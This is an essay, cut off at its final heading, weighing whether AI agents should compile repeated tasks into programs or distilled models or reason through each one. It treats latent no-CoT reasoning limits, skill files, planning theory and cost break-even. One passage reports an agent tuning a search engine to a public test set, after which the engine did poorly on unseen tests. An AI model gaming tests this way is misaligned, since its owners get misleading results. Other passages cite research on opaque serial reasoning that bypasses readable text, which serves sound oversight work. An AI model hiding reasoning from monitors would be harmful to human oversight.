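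Written reasoning can help train a small model to answer without writing out any reasoning itself. In 2023 Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues had a large model produce an answer and an explanation for each example. They trained a small model to produce either one on request, then asked it only for answers in use. On one test of language understanding, a model with 770 million weights, trained on 80 per cent of the available examples, outperformed Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights. The comparison favours the small model because PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt. But a company with thousands of examples of one repetitive task would be choosing between the same two options.

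Many models that developers describe as distilled still reason at length. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included reasoning written by its large model R1. The small models became much better at mathematics because they had learned to write similar reasoning. Each token costs less, but the model still writes out its reasoning for every problem. A specialised model that answers directly saves more and is useful where speed matters, as in robot controllers. Soatto expects agents to create small specialised models for classes of task.

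### How much current models can do without writing

Researchers measure what a model can do without written reasoning by making it answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models could combine several facts this way. One example question asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60 per cent of two-fact questions and 34 per cent of three-fact questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 per cent and 7 per cent.

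All these questions used facts that the models already knew. Newly trained facts are harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the intermediate steps, but could not combine two invented facts. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on two simple routines may perform each one alone but fail to combine them into a more complex one.

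Greenblatt also contributed to a much broader 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which Ward, Gould and Woodruff report results for 14 models on 43 sets of questions, in subjects from mathematics and coding to spotting hidden messages. The team estimated how long a person would need for each question, using recorded times, small trials or a language model's estimates. For each model, they fitted a curve relating success rate to that time and found the question length at which the model answers half the questions correctly. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. As a second measure of difficulty, they counted how many tokens of reasoning an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve each question. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens.

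Ward and colleagues found that the time had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a plausible range of 167 to 691 days. They estimated that it would reach about seven minutes by 2028. An earlier study had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks in which models may reason in writing.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed that mark in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results on 37 of the same sets, with the following percentages of correct answers:

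| Questions answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 84 | 97 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science | 64 | 89 |
| Abstract visual patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Yu and colleagues failed on school mathematics in 2024, but current models have almost solved it. These models learned to do so over their whole training, so the result shows that weights can hold this ability. It doesn't show that distilling a single task into them works well.

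Astra's results are harder to turn into a single length of time. It answered nearly everything correctly on ten of the sets, so the fitted curve put the time at two and a half hours, with no plausible upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of questions lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A reader fairly objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every question longer than two hours. The direct comparison with GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 sets and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

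The puzzles in the table show how uneven this ability is. In KenKen, a player fills a grid so that groups of cells give certain totals, and each number placed restricts the others. Astra solved only KenKen puzzles that take a person well under a minute. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, found a similar limit by lengthening one question. In the shortest version, the model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent when the question described Belgrade as the capital furthest down the Danube instead of naming it, to 62 per cent when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20 per cent when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 per cent on the shortest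 version and almost zero on the rest.

Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in less than two minutes. The number of steps that depend on one another therefore predicts failure better than the time a person would take.

Meaningless text can also help. In tests of Astra, putting the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The numbers give the network more positions at which to compute before it answers, but they may also simply change how the model responds to the prompt. They lowered accuracy on a set of numerical questions about strategy.

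### The fixed-depth limit

Steps that depend on earlier results are difficult because a forward pass has a fixed depth. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, but an ordinary transformer cannot send a result back to an earlier layer except by writing a token and starting another pass. A pass can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of steps it can do in sequence does not grow with the problem.

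Suppose five cards lie in a row, A B C D E, and someone has a list of instructions for rearranging them. The first instruction is to swap the first and third cards, which gives C B A D E. The second is to move the last card to the front, which gives E C B A D. The third is to swap the second and fifth cards, which gives E D B A C. Someone following the list has to carry out the instructions in order.

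A network can save some steps by working in parallel. One layer could combine the first two instructions into a single rearrangement while also combining the third and fourth, the fifth and sixth, and so on. The next layer could combine those results in pairs. Eight instructions would take three rounds, a thousand would take ten, and a million would take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough list will still need more rounds than the network has layers.

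Probably no cleverer method avoids this. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve if each unit can count how many of its inputs are on. In the 1980s, David Barrington had proved that working out the result of a list of rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, whose circuits can deepen slowly as the input grows. Complexity theorists widely assume that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. If so, no amount of training will let a transformer with a fixed number of layers follow arbitrarily long lists of these rearrangements in a single pass.

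The limit still allows some tasks that look serial. Multiplying long numbers and checking whether the number of coin flips is odd or even are both in TC⁰, which is consistent with the successes of Deng and Yu. Simulating an arbitrary computer program, however, is probably harder than rearranging cards, because its steps cannot in general be combined in pairs.

The proof also concerns lists of unlimited length, so only experiments can show how many steps a particular model can manage. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tested models on lists of calculations with four variables, each calculation using earlier results. One list starts with *a* = 8, *b* = 9, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3, then subtracts *d* from *b* to give 6, sets *d* to *a* + 1, which is 9, subtracts *c* from *b* to give 4, and continues for another seventeen steps. Without writing out any steps, Astra could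 handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. It achieved some of this by guessing the likely final value without doing all the steps. On new lists designed to prevent such guesses, Astra still managed about three times the length that any other model tested could.

The reason is uncertain. The news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping a fixed number of times would raise the limit on dependent steps but not remove it. However, *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that some looped designs let the early loops for one token use results from the late loops for the previous token. The chain of dependent steps could then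 grow with the length of the text, even if the text were meaningless. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for companies to report how long such chains can be, based on the longest stretch of computation that never passes through readable text.

Program code avoids the limit because it can repeat a step as often as the input requires. A program for the cards stores their current order, reads an instruction, updates the order and repeats. The same few lines handle three instructions or a million, and only the running time grows. Written reasoning avoids the limit in a similar way, since each new token lets the network start again from the latest result, but every repetition takes at least one forward pass. For a long list of instructions, it is better for a model to call the program, and it can recognise in a single pass that a request needs it.

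## The case for reasoning afresh each time

A procedure stored in program code or trained weights is fixed before the next request arrives, so it handles only the cases that the programmer anticipated or the training examples covered. Suppose a phone user says, "I'm flying to Lisbon tonight, so wake me at the usual time there." The compiled alarm program has no step for a change of time zone. A general model can find out that the usual time is 7:00 and that the phone resets its clock on landing, and then leave the alarm as it is. Nobody had to foresee the request, because the model can apply general knowledge about flights and phones.

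The argument for reasoning through every task is that people often rephrase requests, add exceptions and join requests together. A shop with 50 routines has 1,225 possible pairs, and a customer may want a pair with a condition attached, such as changing the delivery address but cancelling the order if that costs extra. A model can work out how the two routines connect as it reads the request, whereas a programmer has to write code for each connection the shop wants to support.

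The software a routine depends on can also change. If the clock app starts asking for confirmation before it deletes an alarm, an agent can read the question and answer it, while a program may stop or report success with the alarm still set. A firm with 400 routines might have 60 that use the same calendar service, and it would have to check all 60 if that service changed. A firm that relies on a general model may only have to update one page of documentation.

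A better model can also improve performance on many tasks at once. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on most kinds of question, even without written reasoning. An agent that runs each task through a model improves as soon as its owner switches to a better one, although it may get worse at a few tasks. A program compiled from the older model's runs keeps that model's methods, including any clumsy ones.

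The obvious objection is the cost of running a large model each time, though this weakens as prices fall. Reasoning through the steps also gives the model only a chance to detect what is different about a new case, and it may still miss the difference. In the water-jar experiments, people who thought aloud missed the simple solution as often as those who worked silently.

### Procedures kept as text

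An agent can reason afresh each time and still use written guidance from a skill file. The file, usually called SKILL.md, contains the skill's name, a short description and instructions, which may explain when to use a tool, what order to work in and what to avoid. Once the agent's software selects a skill, it puts the full instructions into the model's input, and the model decides how they apply to the case at hand.

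A procedure written as text is easy to change. For the Lisbon request, someone could add the sentence "If the user is travelling, check whether the phone changes time zone by itself." The same sentence would help with a request about a train to another country or a night flight that lands after the alarm is due. A program would need a new branch, and its author would have to decide exactly which requests count as travelling.

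The drawback is that the model reads the file every time. *Adaptive Multi-Resolution Procedural Knowledge Compression for Large Language Models* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study that found that skills shared online average more than 2,000 tokens, with some over 10,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reading 2,000 tokens costs 1.6 cents the first time and 0.04 cents on each later call that finds them in the cache. Reading the file throughout a ten-call task would therefore cost about two cents for 2,000 tokens and about ten cents for 10,000. Either file would still add far less text to the prompt than all of a task family's traces.

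Caching does not always help because, as Wang and colleagues point out, users edit skills freely and run them on many different systems, which makes stored work hard to reuse. Their method, SKIM, shortens the skill instead. A separate network converts the skill into a short series of vectors, which the main model takes in place of the text. Before a skill is used, the main model writes test questions about it and answers them from the full text and from compressed versions of several lengths. SKIM keeps the shortest version whose answers agree closely enough with those from the full text, or the original text if none does. This reduces skills to between 30 and 60 per cent of their original length.

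Procedures are harder to compress than facts. In one example, after an older method compressed a skill, the model could still answer a factual question about it but failed to follow its workflow. Losing one link between a condition and a tool setting can make the whole procedure fail.

SKIM also loses some of the advantages of text. People can still edit the original file, but they cannot read the vectors that the model receives. Each main model needs its own compressor and a small set of extra weights, so a firm that switches models has to prepare its skills again. Compressing a skill is a small step towards compiling it, although the model still determines what to do on every run.

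### A response for every situation

In 1989, researchers argued over a mathematical version of the claim that nobody can foresee enough cases. Two years earlier, Marcel Schoppers had proposed universal plans for robots in unpredictable surroundings, which give an action for every situation the robot could meet. The robot reads its sensors, looks up the situation and acts at once. Schoppers's example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wandered about and knocked them over. A universal plan would already include a response to each interruption, so the robot wouldn't have to stop and plan again, as it would with an ordinary plan.

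Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans would be impossibly large. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors, each of which is either on or off. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2^*n* situations. Suppose it also has *a* possible actions and may take any combination of them, which gives 2^*a* responses. A universal plan assigns one response to each situation, so the number of different plans is

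(2^*a*)^(2^*n*)

With a single action, a plan specifies only whether to act in each situation. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 possible plans, and five sensors give 32 situations and over four billion plans.

Ginsberg then counted how many plans a circuit of a given size could represent. The circuit consists of *g* gates, each of which combines two signals into one, and there are 16 ways to do that. Each gate has two inputs and each action has one, so there are 2*g* + *a* connections to make. Each connection can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. There are therefore at most

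16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*)

circuits of that size. If this number is smaller than the number of plans, most plans don't fit into a circuit with *g* gates. For a single action, the two numbers become equal at about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors, 20 million with 30 and 15 billion with 40. Each extra sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit that a typical plan needs.

Rounding off the actions, such as having a robot move 1.5 inches when the ideal plan calls for 1.6, doesn't help much. Ginsberg noted that the circuit grows exponentially even if it only has to decide whether to act.

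Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can form more than 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan needs a response to each. He also used Schoppers's own example of a baby to argue against him. If the baby keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second, a robot with a fixed response will keep putting the first block back. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks together or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice might depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, so even a simple task can depend on many details.

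### What the counting leaves out

The calculation covers all conceivable plans, and nearly all of those have no pattern. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible pictures with many pixels is enormous. Vision works because real pictures have structure, and Chapman expected the link between what an agent sees and what it should do to have structure too.

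He supported this with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. Blockhead copies a stack of lettered blocks, a task that includes the fruitcake problem as a special case. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can form about 10^56 arrangements. Blockhead acted correctly in all of them, choosing its actions with a circuit of only 152 gates.

Blockhead manages this by tracking a few marked points in the scene and ignoring nearly everything else. To find the bottom block of the stack it is copying, it moves one marker down the stack until it reaches the table. It uses another marker to find a spare block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of the spare one to the table without checking what they are. It then puts the spare block in place, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the procedure. The markers also serve as a small memory, so Blockhead can respond differently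 to the same scene at different stages of the task, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense cannot do.

Some of the work happens outside the 152 gates, in the part that moves the markers and reads the letters. Ginsberg had objected to an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson because it used sensors made for this puzzle, including one that measured how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Chapman's markers are less open to this objection, since most of their operations would be useful for many visual tasks. But Blockhead read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation, so it did not have to interpret an image.

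*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended stored responses on different grounds, describing them as a cache that uses more memory to reduce the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers thought it undesirable either to plan everything on the spot or to store everything, but he favoured storing more than Ginsberg did.

Five years later, *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) challenged the size estimate. Ginsberg had assumed that sensors vary independently, which they rarely do. If one block is on top of another, for example, the lower one can't have a clear top. Schoppers's plans also used variables, so that one rule could apply to any block, much as Soar's rules do. The number of arrangements of *N* blocks is roughly *N*^*N*, but his plans grew only in proportion to *N*^3. Going from 9 blocks to 18 multiplies the number of arrangements by about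 a hundred trillion and the size of the plan by eight.

These replies refute the claim that complete plans must always be huge, but they do not show that plans for messier tasks are small. Some may not be, as Ginsberg's chess example suggests. Moving one piece one square can change which move is best, so a chess program cannot safely ignore most of the board.

Ginsberg also had to explain why his argument didn't rule out planning programs, since a computer running one is a collection of gates too. He answered that people can often work out what to do, and he expected that machines could imitate their methods. He admitted that this depends on the world being predictable. But predictability also makes compact routines possible, so Ginsberg and Chapman relied on the same property of the world to reach different conclusions.

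### A limit on small, fast plans

In 1996 Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström proved a more precise limit. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, give a revised version of the proof. They consider planning problems in which a list of true-or-false facts describes each situation, and each action requires some facts and changes others. They ask for a universal plan with these properties:

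- It reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable.
- The time it takes to choose each action is polynomial in the size of the problem, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power, such as the square or the cube.
- Its size and working memory are polynomial too.

The theorem is that some of these planning problems have no universal plan with all three properties, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, in which a method for one level may call on a solver for the level below. If it collapsed, problems above some level would be no harder than those at that level. Most complexity theorists believe the hierarchy does not collapse, but nobody has proved it.

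The task is easy in principle if we give up either speed or compactness. A decision tree can check each fact once and then give the right action, which is fast, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of facts. A small planner can instead find the shortest plan from the current situation, carry out its first action and then plan again. This is the purest form of reasoning afresh, and it takes little memory but may take a very long time. The planner has to find the shortest plan each time because otherwise it could switch a fact on and off forever, even though each plan would reach the goal if carried out in full.

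The proof turns a hard logical problem into a planning problem. The logical problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a set of clauses such as "A or B or not C". For each number of variables *n*, the proof uses a single planning domain. Some actions permanently set a variable to true or false, and others tick off clauses that the chosen values satisfy. At the start, every possible clause that isn't part of the logical problem is already ticked. The goal is to have every clause ticked, which is possible only if the logical problem has a solution.

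No solution needs more than 8*n*^3 + 2*n* actions, or 8,020 for ten variables. A small, fast universal plan for this domain would therefore solve every logical problem with *n* variables quickly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already shown that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The difficulty arises even when plans are short enough to carry out, and even if no action ever makes a true fact false.

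The theorem gives less support to reasoning afresh than it may seem to. Jonsson and colleagues stress that it applies to any mechanism of limited size and speed, which includes a language model with fixed weights and limited time to think. A general reasoner can avoid the limit by taking longer over hard cases, or it can fail at some of them. Routines can also fail at some cases, but this does little harm if they pass those cases to something with more time.

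An agent that can undo every action can also get around the limit by choosing actions at random. It can then reach any reachable goal with a probability as close to certainty as its designers want. This takes little memory, and each choice is quick, but the number of actions may be enormous.

### Stored rules that don't repay their cost

Even a small, incomplete store of routines can cause trouble. In the 1980s, researchers found that a few correct rules could slow a system down. Wray and colleagues expect language-model agents to run into this problem, known as the utility problem, as well.

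Steven Minton studied the problem with PRODIGY, a planner that examined its own attempts and wrote rules to guide later searches. A rule might tell it to reject an action that was bound to fail, or to prefer one that would not undo something it had already achieved. The planner has to test each rule's conditions even when the rule turns out not to apply. If testing costs *c*, the rule saves *s* when it applies, and it applies in a fraction *f* of tests, the rule is worth keeping only if

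*f* × *s* > *c*

If checking whether the rule applies takes one millisecond and using it saves 40, the rule has to apply more than once in every 40 checks to save time overall.

PRODIGY measured how much time it spent on each rule, estimated the savings and discarded rules that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, reports that it typically kept only about 20 per cent of its rules. With these, it solved problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop two to three times faster, which was close to the speed-up from hand-written rules. Discarding poor rules and simplifying the conditions of the others were both critical to the result. Most of the useful rules came from choices that had failed or goals that had interfered with each other, so a system that stores only its successes may miss some of the most useful rules.

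Minton's filter did not always work. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, point out that PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from a single example and ignored how rules affect one another. It could adopt a set of rules that made it ten times slower than before. COMPOSER measured how much search each candidate rule would have saved over a series of problems, and adopted only those with strong statistical evidence of a benefit. It outperformed the other learning methods they tested in all three domains. In one domain it rightly adopted no rules, since the ones PRODIGY adopted there did harm. However, a method with a stricter statistical guarantee required so much evidence that it approved no rules within the 100 training problems.

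### Fewer steps and a longer wait

Soar had a form of the utility problem in which single rules were very slow to test. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured eight tasks before and after chunking. A step here is one action by a rule:

| Task | Times fewer steps | Times longer per step | Overall effect on speed |
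|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 4 times slower |
| Two queens | 5.2 | 17 | 3 times slower |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | Slightly slower |
| Eight Puzzle | 6.5 | 7 | Almost unchanged |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5 times faster |
| Water jug | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5 times faster |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5 times faster |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10 times faster |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of steps Soar took in every task, but it saved no time in half of them. Counting only steps would therefore have wrongly suggested that chunking always helped.

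Soar had to search through combinations of moves to test the slow rules. On a grid where every point has four neighbours, a rule might apply if there is a route of three moves from the current point to the goal. To test it, Soar has to consider 4 first moves, 16 pairs and 64 sequences of three. When Soar solved the original problem, other knowledge had steered it towards good moves. The new rule left that guidance out, so each test required a larger search than the deliberate reasoning the rule replaced.

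Tambe and colleagues found such rules in only four of the several dozen tasks that people had tried in Soar. They solved the problem by restricting how rules could describe a situation, so that testing a rule could never take long. But Soar may then need many narrow rules in place of one general rule.

In 1996 Kim and Rosenbloom found a less restrictive solution, in which each rule preserves both the guidance and the structure of the original reasoning. On a set of grid tasks, Soar averaged 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 seconds with rules that kept only the guidance, and 0.34 seconds with rules that kept both. They also cite work by others in which a system learned more than a million rules and still used them efficiently. A large store of rules therefore need not be slow if each rule takes little computation to test and the system can search the store well.

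### One extra choice

Macro-operators also add to the planner's work, because each one is an extra option to consider at every point. Etzioni (1992) showed in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Speedup Learning* that this extra work can outweigh the benefit even if the macro-operator fails to help in only a tiny fraction of problems.

Suppose a planner has two options at each point and must look 20 steps ahead, which gives about a million sequences. A new macro-operator does ten of those steps at once. The planner now has three options but needs only 11 steps, so there are about 177,000 sequences and the search is six times faster. But on a problem where the macro-operator is useless, the planner still needs 20 steps, with three options at each, which gives 3.5 billion sequences. If one problem in a thousand is like this, the average rises to about 3.7 million sequences per problem, so the planner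 is three and a half times slower overall than it was without the macro-operator.

Etzioni's result applies as problems grow, unless the macro-operator shortens the search enough everywhere. A time limit would also prevent the worst cases from dominating the average. Soar's rules for choosing between moves avoid this particular slowdown because they reduce the number of options.

The value of a learned routine also depends on the kind of task. Subramanian and Feldman (1990), in *The Utility of EBL in Recursive Domain Theories*, studied tasks whose solutions contain smaller versions of the same task, such as clearing a tower by removing the top block and then clearing what remains. They found that combining such steps into larger rules was not worthwhile without strong assumptions about which problems would come next. For example, a rule that clears exactly three blocks is useful only if towers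 of three are common. A program with a loop can clear a tower of any height, so this is a reason to choose a routine's form carefully rather than to avoid routines.

### Choosing from a library of skills

Agents that use skill files face a new version of the utility problem. Choosing the right file takes effort, even when no file is relevant. If a model reads a 50-token description of each skill before it chooses, a library of 1,000 skills adds 50,000 tokens to its input, about 25 times the length of the average skill it then loads. A search program could shorten the list, but it might leave out the skill the model needs.

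Some results from 2026 suggest a poorly organised library can also worsen decisions. Guo and colleagues' agent did much worse at simulated housework when its library held many overlapping functions than when it held a few merged ones. The merged functions were also more general, so the number of choices may not explain the whole difference. The system in *PreAct* did worse on unfamiliar desktop tasks with its library than without it. Both results concern stored programs, and skill files may behave differently because the model can ignore instructions that don't fit.

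Chapman described much the same advantage of written instructions in 1989. He argued that people use plans flexibly and have to work out how the words apply to their situation. A plan for an intelligent reader can therefore be much simpler than the activity it describes, since it has to cover only the points where the right action isn't obvious. Online skills are long on average, which suggests that many authors write down far more than these points, or that their tasks have many of them.

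### Compiling some cases and reasoning about the rest

The objections to universal plans apply to compiling everything, which few people now propose. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought Chapman and Schoppers would accept this distinction. In his original article, he had already accepted that an agent could prepare for all reasonably likely situations, as long as it could plan again when something unexpected happened.

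The utility problem applies to a partial store too, but it only limits which routines are worth keeping. The system has to check for each stored routine on every request. A routine for a frequent request can save more computation than those checks use, while a routine for a rare one may not. A firm can make this calculation separately for each routine and use the general model for requests whose routines aren't worth storing.

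Chapman was sceptical of such combinations. He thought planning required so much computation, and systems of fixed responses took so little account of future consequences, that joining them would combine the worst features of both. His view was reasonable for the planners of 1989, which often had to search through huge numbers of possible futures. A language model can usually propose a sensible next action without such a search, so it is much more practical to combine with a set of routines.

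A system that combines routines with a general model still needs a way to recognise when the routines don't apply. In Nilsson's version of a universal plan, one of the possible responses was to start planning. Ginsberg accepted that this would work, but noted that the stored plan would have to mark the situations that required planning. Without such marks, a routine will run in cases it wasn't meant for, and the general model won't be used to reason about them.

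## Speed and cost

When a slow response is still useful, the value of a fast routine depends on the price of running the model and how often the task recurs. For example, an agent that takes a minute to clear old songs out of a music library costs its owner a little money, but nobody is waiting for the result. Other tasks need a fast response whatever it costs. A glass that slips off a kitchen counter reaches the floor in less than half a second, so a robot that takes a second to react is too late, however cheap the model is to run.

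### The break-even count

Suppose an agent run costs *a*, a run of the routine costs *r*, and making the routine costs *C*. After *N* runs the agent has cost *Na* and the routine has cost *C* + *Nr*. The two are equal when

*N* = *C*/(*a* − *r*)

In the AppWorld study, García-Carrasco and colleagues spent $0.126 making a program to remove songs. Each agent run cost $0.0041, while each program run cost nothing because it called no model. The program therefore broke even by the 31st run (0.126 / 0.0041 = 30.7).

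Writing the program cost $0.050 of the $0.126, and the 17 agent runs that supplied the traces cost the rest. A firm that had already paid for those runs while serving its users would need to recover only the $0.050, which would take 13 more runs.

The routine's running cost matters little unless it is close to the agent's. If the song program cost a tenth as much to run as the agent, the number of runs needed to break even would rise from 31 to 35. If it cost half as much, the number would rise to 62. The formula also works for time. Compiling the song program took 3.6 minutes and each run saved about a minute, so four runs saved more time than compiling took.

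Cheaper models barely change the count if a model also does the compiling. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), the model used in the study costs twice as much at peak hours as at other times. The study used peak prices. At off-peak prices, *C* falls to $0.063 and *a* to about $0.002, so the count is still 31, but the total saving over 10,000 runs falls from about $41 to about $20. If prices fell tenfold from their peak level, the count would again be 31 and the saving about $4, and at some still lower price the saving would be too small to matter.

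The break-even number of runs does depend on model prices if people do part of the work. If someone earning $60 an hour spends an hour checking the song program, the program breaks even after about 14,700 runs. If model prices fall tenfold and wages stay the same, that number rises to about 146,000. Cheaper inference therefore weakens the case for a routine most when a person has to approve it.

### How long a routine has to last

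A routine also has to reach its break-even count before conditions change. Someone who clears out songs once a week needs 31 weeks to break even, and will never get there if the music app changes every six months in a way that stops the program from working. A firm with a hundred such requests a day breaks even on the first day, and would still come out ahead if it recompiled every week.

The timing of the change is usually unknown, but a rough probability is enough to estimate how long the routine will last. If the routine has a 2 per cent chance of breaking for good before each run, it will last 49 runs on average, which is enough for the song program. At 5 per cent it will last 19, which is too few. The estimate assumes that the failure does no damage and that the owner notices it at once.

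Falling prices can prevent a routine from paying for itself even if it never breaks. The owner pays *C* at today's prices, while the agent runs it replaces would have become cheaper over time. Suppose the price of an agent run falls steadily by a factor of *k* each year, the task recurs *f* times a year, and the routine costs nothing to run. All the future savings then add up to about *fa*/ln *k*, so the routine repays its cost only if

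*f* > *N* × ln *k*

If prices fall thirteenfold each year, ln *k* is about 2.6 and the song task has to recur at least 79 times a year. The savings on a weekly task would never cover the cost of compiling it, however long the program kept working.

### How fast prices are falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given test score falls thirteenfold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on a graduate-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but the rate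 slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At that slower rate, the weekly song program would only just repay its cost.

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* shows that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that smaller models catch up with larger ones and that newer models need fewer tokens. To solve about 27 per cent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 wrote 5 million that December. According to the article, small models trained on larger ones' outputs tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the benchmark trend may overstate the saving on real work.

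Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall by tracking list prices across the whole market and adjusting them for the models' capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 per cent. The price of any particular model fell by only about 7 per cent a year, since most of the improvement came from new models. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but had too little data on token use to test Epoch AI's result.

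The right figure depends on whether an agent's owner changes models. A firm that keeps looking for the cheapest model able to do a task may see prices fall at something like Epoch AI's rate. A firm that stays with the same model will see hardly any fall, and its weekly song program would repay its cost after about seven months.

Zhu's data also end just before a round of steep price cuts. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the changes, which include these between early summer and the end of September, in dollars per million tokens:

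| Model line | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's small model, Luna | 1 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 6 → 0.50 |
| OpenAI's larger model, Sol | 5 → 2 | 0.50 → 0.10 | 30 → 10 |
| Anthropic's Opus | 5 → 4 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 25 → 20 |

Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96 to 99 per cent of the cost of a coding agent. The share is lower in short tasks, but caching had already cut the cost of the AppWorld agent to one eleventh. Caching discounts reduce the same expense that a compiled program avoids.

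Low token prices may not last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose this year while token prices plunged, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers. If providers later raise prices to cover their costs, agents will cost more to run, but the cost of running a program that calls no model will stay the same.

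New abilities are also expensive to use at first. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs, which raise the cost of every run. Epoch AI replies that such costs fall quickly once a model has the ability. Both can be right, and if they are, a routine is probably worth most for a task that only the newest models can do and that recurs many times in the first few months.

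### Fast code is cheaper to write

The models that make reasoning cheaper also make routines cheaper to write. If a programmer charged $500 to write the song program, it would take about 122,000 runs to recover the fee at a saving of $0.0041 a run. If a coding agent can do the same work for $0.50, it would take about 122 runs to recover the cost.

*There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, an essay by a programmer who used to work on search engines, estimates that some difficult work on making programs faster now costs roughly a thousandth of what it used to. The programmer spent about two minutes asking an agent to tune a text-search program to their own past searches. On later searches, it was 2 per cent faster than the standard program. That gain was worth two minutes, though it would have been too small to justify hiring an engineer.

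Code fitted this closely to past use may do badly on anything else. An agent spent a month speeding up an earlier version of the search engine using a public set of tests. On tests the agent had not seen, the engine was more than ten times slower than the best engines. The engine improved a great deal after the author told the agent that such tests existed. The author warns that a program tuned to old searches may handle new ones poorly if the user's habits change, so cheap code makes a routine easier to replace but does not make it last longer.

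### When the answer comes too late

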